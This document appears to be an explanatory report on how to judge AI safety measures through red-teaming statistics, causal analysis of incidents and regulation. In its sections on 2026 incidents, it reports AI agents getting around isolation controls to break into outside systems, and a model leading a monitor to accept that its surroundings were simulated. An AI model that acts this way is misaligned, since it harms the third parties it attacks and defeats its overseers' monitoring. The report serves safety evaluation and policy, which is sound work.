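In its example, one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none, which gives an estimated total of 12, as if the two had missed nothing. But the second reviewer overlooked all 12 known defects, so that reviewer's failure to find others is no evidence that there are none.

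The formulas also assume that the teams' successes are independent, and the earlier results on separately written programs give reason to doubt this. Suppose there are 10 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 11 flaws, 8.3 of which the other team also finds. The first formula then gives a total of about 15, when the true number is 30. The company would think that about one flaw remained, when about 16 did. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A large estimated remainder is still a good reason to keep looking, but a company that stops because the estimate is small may leave many flaws unfound.

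### Reports, repairs and retests

A finding is of little use if readers can't tell what the testers counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't state how many of those were harmful. The missing figure is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

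Some findings never lead to a fix. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some may skip this step because they are eager to deploy. Feffer and colleagues found that flaws researchers had reported to AI companies mostly persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to reveal its training data, but only after the researchers published their method, 90 days after notifying the company.

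*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example of a repair record. It tested a set of automatic checks on AI agents' work by planting defects. In the four categories where the checks had gaps, they let through 14 of 17 defects before the repairs and none afterwards. But a retest on the same defects can't show whether the repairs would stop similar ones. Ofcom describes a hypothetical chatbot whose filter misses misspelled requests. Its owner fixes this by adding to the list of prohibited prompts. The filter would then block the old misspellings but might still miss a new one. The retest therefore needs new attacks, as well as harmless requests to check whether the repair blocks too much.

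Developers with limited time also have to decide which attacks to learn from. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* gave a small open model examples of ten attack types, one type at a time, as a defence, then measured its safety on attacks left out of those examples. The types that most often succeeded against the undefended model were not reliably the most useful. One type that never succeeded ranked second for improving the defence, while the most successful type ranked seventh. The rank correlation between success and usefulness was 0.215, though with only ten types the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75.

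The same study also tested defences based on different sets of attack types for another small model. It scored them from 0 to 1, mostly for resisting attacks but also for answering harmless requests. The two most successful attack types gave a score of 0.57, slightly worse than the average of 0.62 for random pairs, while the best pair found scored 0.85. The four most successful types did much better, scoring 0.86 against 0.94 for the best set of four found. Attack success is therefore of some use in deciding what a developer should fix first, but it is unreliable.

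Finally, evaluators should check whether the results affect the decision to release. Before the exercise, the company should write down which results would delay or cancel the release. Afterwards, it should record what it did and what it would have done without the exercise. If the company would release the system whatever the results, the exercise can reduce risk only by leading to repairs. Ofcom lists keeping the option of stopping a launch as good practice, and reports that OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which imitates voices, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. A record with no changed decisions doesn't prove that the exercise failed, since good packages should pass. But it is a bad sign if the team has repeatedly found serious flaws and the company has released the system each time without fixing them.

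### How far a clean result can move belief

When testers find nothing, there is nothing to repair, so the result can only change how confident people should be. Kaur calculates this change using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the risk is too high, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the risk is too high by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

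If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

where p₁ is a harm rate that would be too high and p₀ is one that would be acceptable. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate. A model with the higher rate would give no harmful answers 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, which also happens to be 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

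Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, within a fixed budget, the *evidential ceiling* of a test. For a benchmark, no result is more reassuring than zero harmful answers, so a limit on the number of prompts also limits how much reassurance it can give. The lowest harm rate for which a clean result can reach a target ratio τ is about

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

where N is the largest feasible number of prompts and r is the acceptable rate divided by the rate that is too high. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds (τ = 0.5) only if the higher rate is at least 0.000014, or about 1 in 72,000. Below that boundary, no feasible benchmark can certify safety to this standard, and the developer needs other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger lies below it, because nobody has reliable rates for the worst ones.

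Benchmarks give much stronger evidence about common harms. If a harm rate of 1 in 100 would be too high, 458 prompts without a harmful answer reduce the odds of that rate tenfold. Kaur adds that, with this threshold, a clean run of 520 prompts is 1.4 times as much evidence of a lower rate as a run with one harmful answer. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers in 520, so even a run with one suggests that the rate is lower.

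The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide as much information as about 274 independent prompts, and the ratio in Kaur's main example would rise from 0.77 to about 0.87.

### Discrimination matters more than attack success

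A red team that adapts its attacks can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list, provided that it gets different results from safe and unsafe models. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, where each campaign is a complete red-teaming exercise:

| Campaigns that succeed against unsafe models | Campaigns that succeed against safe models | Likelihood ratio for one clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
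| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

Attack success against unsafe models is the same in every row, but the amount of evidence a campaign provides differs. Five clean campaigns at the rates in the middle row provide less evidence than one at the rates in the top row. The bottom row applies to a team that can get past any model's protections given enough time. Such a team has to report something that differs between models, such as how long each attack took. CSET suggests measuring how much the prompts needed to get past the protections change from one version of a model to the next. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which Kaur cites, concludes that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

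A campaign counts as one trial no matter how many prompts it contains, because testers base each prompt on the answers to earlier ones. To estimate the rates in the table, a developer has to run campaigns against a model known to have the problem, called a *positive control*, and against models known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate. If the model under test behaves better when it notices an evaluation, while the positive control does not, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

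### When a company needs the exercise

Suppose experience with similar packages suggests a 20% chance that the invented company's package is insufficient. Its red team flags 70% of insufficient packages and wrongly flags 10% of sufficient ones. A result is "clean" when the team doesn't flag the package as missing the threshold, even if a few attacks succeed.

| Of 100 such packages (invented example) | Insufficient | Sufficient | Total |
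|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Clean | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

After a clean result, the chance that the package is insufficient is 6/78, or about 8%. If the company tolerates a chance of at most 10%, it can justify deployment after a clean result but not before the exercise. The exercise is therefore needed to justify the claim that the package is sufficient, unless other evidence would also justify it.

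Lowering the chance that the package is insufficient from 20% to 10% means lowering the odds from 0.25 to 0.11, which takes a likelihood ratio of 0.44 or less. The red team's clean result is strong enough, with a ratio of 0.33 (30%/90%). Any other evidence with a ratio of 0.44 or less could replace it, perhaps evidence from a closely monitored release to a few users. A clean result with a ratio of 0.77, as in Kaur's example, would leave the chance at 16%. So would a clean result from a weaker red team that caught only 30% of insufficient packages and raised as many false alarms as the first team. Either team would satisfy a rule that merely required the company to carry out red-teaming.

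The verdict also depends on the tolerance. If the company tolerated only 5%, one clean result would not be enough, because it leaves the chance at 8%. A second clean result, from a team with the same error rates, would lower the chance to 2.7% if that team's errors were independent of the first team's. If the second team made exactly the same errors as the first, the chance would stay at 8%.

None of this makes the packages safer unless the company acts on the results. If it releases the flagged packages unchanged, 20 of the 100 packages in use will be insufficient, the same as without a red team. If it holds them back, 6 of the 78 packages in use will be insufficient, but it will also have delayed 8 sufficient ones.

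### The charge of "security theater"

In October 2023, a US presidential order on AI safety mentioned red-teaming eight times. The following year, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that protects few people. They examined six public exercises, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. It was often unclear whether developers had dealt with the problems.

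Feffer and colleagues did not argue against red-teaming itself. In every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they described existing evaluations as "necessary but perhaps insufficient tests of safety". They also acknowledged that companies may do more in private. Their evidence raises serious doubts about the later links in the chain, but it can't show whether red-teaming was necessary, because nobody knows what the same companies would have released without it.

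Since then, researchers have made it easier to tell useful red-teaming from exercises done for show. Developers can use AuditBench to measure how many hidden behaviours their methods find, and Kaur's formulas to calculate how much evidence a clean result provides. Practice has improved more slowly. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that red-teaming still had no established best practices. Over half of the tools CSET surveyed used AI models to score the answers, and none of their documentation discussed how reliable those scores were. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Those documents date from 2023 to 2025, so the review can't show whether reporting has improved since.

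The best argument for red-teaming is that testers can follow up a surprising answer or try a trick that appeared last week, while a benchmark's prompts are harder to update. Even so, Ofcom advises firms to treat red-teaming as one of many evaluation tools. A benchmark can put a limit on common harms, and reports from users can reveal problems that no tester thought of. Firms can't red-team for some harms at all. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so firms there can't directly test whether a model will produce it, and any claim that a package prevents it has to rest on other evidence.

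## Finding out from an incident which measure was needed

An incident can reveal a route to harm that no tester thought of. It also shows how staff and outside companies react to a real attack. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. It found out how the models behave in that situation when they broke into other organisations' systems.

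An incident is like a removal test with only one arm. The developer knows what happened with some measures absent or broken, and has to work out whether the harm would still have occurred if each of these measures had been present and working.

### Where the but-for test misleads

This is the but-for question that courts ask, applied to a missing measure. Three invented incidents at the chatbot company show how the answer can be misleading. In each, an attacker gets past the chatbot's trained refusals and obtains a harmful response.

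In the *double crash*, both filters are down, and either would have blocked the answer if it had been working. The harm would not have happened without both failures, but this doesn't show that the company needs both filters, since repairing either would have been enough.

In the *simultaneous leak*, the attacker sends the request at once through the website, where the output filter has crashed, and through a phone app that the company never connected to the filter. Fixing only one channel would have left the other open, so the but-for test counts neither gap as a cause, just as it counts neither of the two fires that merge and burn down a house.

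In the *early leak*, the attacker gets the answer through the website. If the website's filter had worked, they would have tried the app next and succeeded. The website's failure *pre-empted* the app's. The but-for test again identifies no cause, even though the answer came through the website.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, addressed such cases in *Causes and Explanations* by asking the but-for question while holding some other facts fixed. Halpern later revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In the revised version, one or more events are an *actual cause* of a harm if they meet three conditions:

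1. The events and the harm both happened.
2. If the events had gone differently, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the harm would not have happened.
3. No smaller group of these events meets the second condition.

The third condition excludes irrelevant factors, as Mackie's requirement of a minimal set does. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the condition stops a sneeze from counting as part of the cause of a forest fire.

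To apply the definition to the early leak, we hold fixed the fact that no answer came through the app. If the website's filter had worked, the attacker would then have gotten nothing, so the filter's failure is the actual cause. In the simultaneous leak, neither failure alone meets the definition, whatever we hold fixed, and the cause is the two failures together.

| Invented incident | But-for causes | Actual cause (revised definition) | Repairs that would have prevented the harm |
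|---|---|---|---|
| Double crash | Each filter's failure | Each filter's failure | Either filter |
| Simultaneous leak | None | Both gaps together | Both channels |
| Early leak | None | The website's failure | Both channels |

Earlier versions of the definition would count each gap in the simultaneous leak as a cause by itself. The revised definition does not, which is more useful to an engineer because closing only one gap would not have stopped the leak. But even the revised definition does not identify the necessary repairs in the early leak. The website's failure explains how the answer got out, but if the company repairs only the website, the answer will leak through the app.

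An investigator can tell the early leak from the simultaneous one only if the logs record which channel delivered the answer. Halpern's paper makes the same point with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, but the two throws are indistinguishable in a model that records only who threw.

The verdict also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and the forest burns in June instead. The rain is a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire. A company investigating a breach should likewise decide whether to explain why the breach happened that day or why it happened at all.

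### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, apply these ideas to simulated cars. A neural network steers a car along a track with obstacles until it crashes. The researchers can then remove any obstacles and run the same scene again. They define two kinds of explanation:

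- A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash when all the others are gone. No smaller part of the set does so.
- A *necessary explanation* is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash. Again, no smaller part of the set does so.

In the main example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two could not cause it by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 also works, but that is not very informative. An engineer who knows how to reproduce a failure may therefore not know how to avoid it. In a safety incident, the obstacles correspond to failed or missing measures, and a necessary explanation is a set of repairs that would have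 prevented the incident, with no superfluous repairs in it.

With 19 obstacles, there are more than 500,000 sets to try. Yaacov and colleagues first test 50 random changes to the scene and note which ones prevent the crash. They use the results to estimate each obstacle's *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2. The program then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash disappears, and looks for a smaller set among those it removed.

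They compared the guided search with trying every set in order of size, on 15 kinds of track with 15 to 19 obstacles. The obstacle the car hit had to stay in place. The guided search needed fewer runs in every comparison, from 5% fewer (324 instead of 340) to 78% fewer (97 instead of 447).

They also used necessary explanations to find similar scenes in which the car did not have the original crash. In the simpler of two simulators, this always worked, but so did random changes. In the harder one, it worked more often than random changes or DeCaF, a rival method that learns from earlier successes and failures. The scenes it found were also closer to the original in almost every setting, which was its advantage over random changes in the simpler simulator.

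A necessary explanation covers only the crash under investigation, and the car might hit something else once the obstacles are gone. Unlike an obstacle, an attacker also adapts and will look for another route when one is closed, so a repair that would have stopped the original sequence of events may not stop the next attempt.

### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), while looking for solutions to their test tasks, the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

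OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left it connected.

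| What the barrier was for | OpenAI's July breach | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous cyber activity | Absent on purpose | Absent on purpose |
| Telling the model where to stop | Usual product instructions absent | No statement of which systems were off limits |
| Keeping the model off the internet | Failed when agents got around it | Failed through misconfiguration |
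| Noticing trouble and stopping the run | Alarms sounded, but testing went on | Mostly limited to later checks of a sample |
| Training the model to hold back | Failed | Failed in two incidents; in the third, the model stopped itself, but only after a break-in |
| Protecting outside organisations | Failed at Hugging Face, though it refused some attempts at wider access; a hosting company's isolation held | Failed at all three; a public software registry removed a malicious package within an hour |

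In the OpenAI case, the company made a repair before the harm occurred. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had identified, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and the breach of Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

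Repairing those flaws was therefore not enough to prevent the breach. Stopping the tests on 27 June, or keeping them off after 5 July, would almost certainly have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. The alarms worked on both dates, but OpenAI had no rule requiring a test to stop after such an alarm until someone had explained it.

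OpenAI argues that other measures would have caught the incident. In preliminary experiments, its usual product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An alert would have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the run, which did not happen on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

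Outside checks of this account are limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Both early alerts fall outside that period.

Anthropic's incidents resemble the double crash. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and it found that the cyber classifiers in one of its products would have blocked all three. But those classifiers react to the test instructions themselves, so they would have stopped each test before it began. A company that wants to measure what its models can do has to switch the classifiers off, so it can't count them as a replacement for isolation.

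### Replaying the incident

Anthropic had full transcripts, so it could run other monitors over them to see which would have stepped in.

| Monitor | Malicious package (Claude Mythos 5) | Third-party break-in (internal model) | Attack on a real company (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Review of each action before it runs | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% | Denies 55% |
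| Later review of transcripts | Probably misses it | Flags it, but only because the model admitted the harm | Flags it |

The later review flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When the model's reasoning was hidden from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. A measure that looks adequate for two of the incidents would therefore have missed the one that worries Anthropic most.

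Replays can also test an explanation of an incident. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. If that was the cause, Mythos 5 should have stopped when shown that the internet was real. The researchers restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the environment was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

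Another replay casts doubt on a barrier that seemed to hold. The internal model had ended its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off in only about 5% of runs. Because a system with random outputs can act differently each time, the answer to the but-for question is a rate, and one incident provides only one sample for estimating it.

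Anthropic had also suggested that clearer limits in the instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In replays, a reminder of the limits immediately before the next step stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs, while the same reminder three steps earlier stopped it in 40%. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start might have lost its effect, but it might equally have prevented the behavior from starting. The replays can't settle which, because they begin after the behavior had started. They also relied on another model to make up the responses from the outside world.

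To test a measure that acts during training, the developer has to retrain the model from an earlier stage. Anthropic left some exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later trained another version, from a shared earlier stage, with more of these exercises. In simulated scenarios, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. This supports Anthropic's view that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented the incident.

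### What incident records leave out

Incident files contain only failures. In the invented package A + B, 80 of 1,000 misuse attempts get past the trained refusals, and the output filter stops 72 of those 80. The company's incident file contains the other 8, and the filter failed in every one. A manager who reads only that file would think the filter useless, although it stops 90% of what reaches it.

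A record of near misses would include the 72, and it would show how often each barrier comes under attack and how often it holds. Finding out how many of the 72 another measure would have stopped would still take a removal test. Near misses can also expose a weak barrier before anyone is hurt. OpenAI staff had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a search of the company's internal tests found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising any outside system.

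Some failures leave no record because nobody notices them. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August.

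To judge whether a condition contributed to an incident, investigators need to know how common it was when nothing went wrong. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used to coordinate. The gap between these percentages suggests that unsolvable tasks pushed the agents towards forbidden methods, and that checking whether tasks are solvable is a safety measure. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make that check.

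The repairs that follow an incident are poor evidence of its cause. Both companies changed their isolation, monitoring and training within weeks, so any of these changes, or none, could explain a period without incidents afterwards. Anthropic says that some of its changes go beyond what was strictly needed in response to the incidents. If the invented company has one serious incident a year on average and responds to the latest with a useless repair, it still has a 78% chance of getting through the next three months without another. It would need three years without an incident to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Replaying the incident in a sealed copy of the system, with and without the repair, could give a provisional answer much sooner.

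## What auditors and regulators can require

An auditor has to judge each measure from the results of removal tests, tests of combinations or replayed incidents. A regulator then has to decide which of these judgments justify a rule that binds every company.

### From results to verdicts

In the table below, "sufficient" and "insufficient" mean that the confidence bounds on the failure rate settle the question. "Unsettled" means that they don't.

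| Full package | Same package without the measure | Other packages | Verdict on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown to be sufficient | Any result | Any result | Undetermined |
| Sufficient | Unsettled | Any result | Undetermined |
| Sufficient | Insufficient | Every package without the measure is insufficient | Indispensable |
| Sufficient | Insufficient | At least one package without it is sufficient | Replaceable |
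| Sufficient | Insufficient | Some packages without it are untested or unsettled, and none is known to be sufficient | Needed within this package, but undetermined whether indispensable or replaceable |
| Sufficient | Sufficient | Another sufficient package needs the measure | Replaceable |
| Sufficient | Sufficient | No sufficient package in the tests needs it | No contribution shown |

"No contribution shown" means only that the tests found no package that needs the measure to meet this threshold. The measure may still prevent some harm or serve as a backup against a trick nobody has found yet.

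In the invented example, every measure is undetermined after 1,000 attempts per package because no package has been shown to be sufficient. Suppose the company runs more attempts and the failure rates stay the same. To show that trained refusals (A) are indispensable, it needs about 7,000 attempts to show that A + B is sufficient and about 1,400 to show that B + C is insufficient. To show that the output filter (B) is replaceable, it has to show that A + B and A + C are both sufficient. Testing A + C takes about 27,000 attempts because its rate of 9 harmful completions per 1,000 is so close to the threshold of 10.

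Proving that a measure has a substitute can therefore take several times as much testing as proving that it has none. If a company stops testing early, the correct verdict is that the output filter is needed within A + B, and that whether anything can replace it is undetermined. The company may be tempted to call the filter indispensable because it hasn't proved that a substitute exists.

### When a rule should name a measure

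The verdicts suggest a rule for regulators:

- If a measure is indispensable, name it.
- If some measures can replace one another, require one of them. In the invented example, the rule would be "trained refusals and at least one of the two filters".
- Otherwise, require proof that the package keeps the risk below the threshold, and let the company choose the measures.

Regulators can seldom use the first option for measures that block harm. A company can show that a measure is indispensable given its own list of alternatives, but a regulator has to consider every package that any regulated company could build. Measures that supply evidence are better candidates. No company can prove an outcome without some evidence about the whole package, so a regulator can require tests of the assembled package without knowing which filters it contains.

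A list of substitutes also has to specify how well each must work, because otherwise a filter that blocks almost nothing would qualify. The list may have to include combinations of measures. In the chatbot defence that Ahmed and colleagues tested, it took two layers to replace the third at one of the thresholds.

Named measures have the main advantage of being easy to check. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that an output filter is running, while a small company may be unable to afford a test with 7,000 attacks. Named measures are also useful when a harm is too rare to test for. A regulator can reasonably require a cheap measure that clearly blocks a plausible route to such a harm, even without proof that the measure is necessary. Isolating dangerous tests from the internet is one example.

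The drawback of requiring specific measures is that a company can comply without making its system safe. Suppose a regulator requires every chatbot to have an input filter and an output filter. In the invented example, the company could comply with B + C, the only pair that fails. An inspector would find both filters working and approve a package that allows 15 harmful completions per 1,000 attempts. The company would also have to keep both filters even after someone invented a better measure.

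Requiring an outcome avoids both problems, but a company can still treat the test as box-ticking if it chooses the threshold, the attackers and the grader. A weak red team will find almost any package sufficient. The regulator therefore also needs to set rules for the test, including the attackers' skill and time, the number of attempts, and a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

The case for requiring outcomes rather than specific measures is stronger when harms are common enough to test. For rarer harms, a regulator could name measures but let a company use a substitute that it has shown to work at least as well. Each request to use a substitute would add to the evidence about which measures can replace one another. The list of named measures should also have an expiry date, because a measure that is indispensable now may later have a substitute.

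### What the rules demanded at the end of 2026

Most of the main rules for developers of the most advanced models require companies to describe their own precautions and follow them. None of the rules requires a specific filter or form of training.

| Rule | Listed measures | Disclosure | Audit or outside evaluation | Proof of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Examples to consider | To the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation, with exemptions | Partly, against the company's own criteria |
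| California SB 53 | No | Published safety framework | No | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Annual reports by designated auditors | Voluntary | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | Public register of auditors | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | No |
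| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, unspecified | None to the public | Outside assessment of controls | No |

The European Union comes closest to requiring proof that a package is sufficient. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for the small number of companies with the most advanced models. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the binding AI Act. According to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), companies must set an acceptable level of risk before deployment and adopt "appropriate and proportionate mitigations where possible". They then weigh the risk against that level, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which adds that the code gives examples of mitigations to consider.

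A company that follows the code has to compare a risk with a threshold, as a test of sufficiency requires. But the company sets the threshold itself, so a package could pass because the threshold is lax.

The code also requires evaluation by independent outsiders. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions, one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for a company whose model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption relies partly on similar benchmark scores, which are weak evidence about a whole package because the same measures can work differently with another model, as the guardrails in NRT-Bench did.

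The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, this power covers new models first and existing ones from 2027.

The main US laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The other two laws are similar, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the shared core as a published framework, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

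Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party each year, starting in January 2028, for an "independent audit of compliance". The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether its safety measures are sufficient. The law also requires the company's framework to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment. An auditor can therefore confirm that this review took place even if its conclusion was wrong.

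The act defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not limit how likely such an incident may be, so a claim sheet's line for harm and threshold would have the harm but not the threshold.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. But the law explicitly does not require any developer "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". A developer might still choose an audit because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm.

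An earlier draft of SB 813 gave auditors more scope to test whether safety measures were sufficient. Its definition of an audit included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", as well as checks that a system complied with state law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final definition covers only controls, processes and systems "necessary for compliance with state law". From January 2029, AB 1405 requires these auditors to register with the state and have no interests that could compromise their independence.

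In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method. Under the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended".

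Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) uses the same phrase for what Illinois expects companies to demonstrate, and describes this as a significant change from relying on companies' own reports. The change is an improvement because such an audit could reveal a crashed filter. But controls can operate as intended even when the package is insufficient, as both filters do in the invented package B + C.

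### Who has to prove what

Congress could override the state rules before the first Illinois audit. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. According to an explanation one of its sponsors issued on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described states as still acting without a comprehensive federal law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Congress that takes office in January to press for rules on advanced models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

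Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review developers and their models. The department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm. The thresholds for such harm, which resemble those in Illinois, are more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

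This puts the burden of proof on the government. Who bears that burden can matter as much as the threshold when tests are inconclusive. In the invented example, the results after 1,000 attempts per package are inconclusive for A + B, A + C, B + C and the full package. If the company had to prove that its package was sufficient, it could release none of the four, but if a regulator had to prove that a package was insufficient, the company could release any of them, including B + C. A company that bears the burden has a reason to pay for more tests, while one that doesn't may prefer to leave the question unresolved.

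### How developers' own frameworks score

A compliance audit can be only as strict as the promises it checks, so it depends on what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers initially scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed every score.

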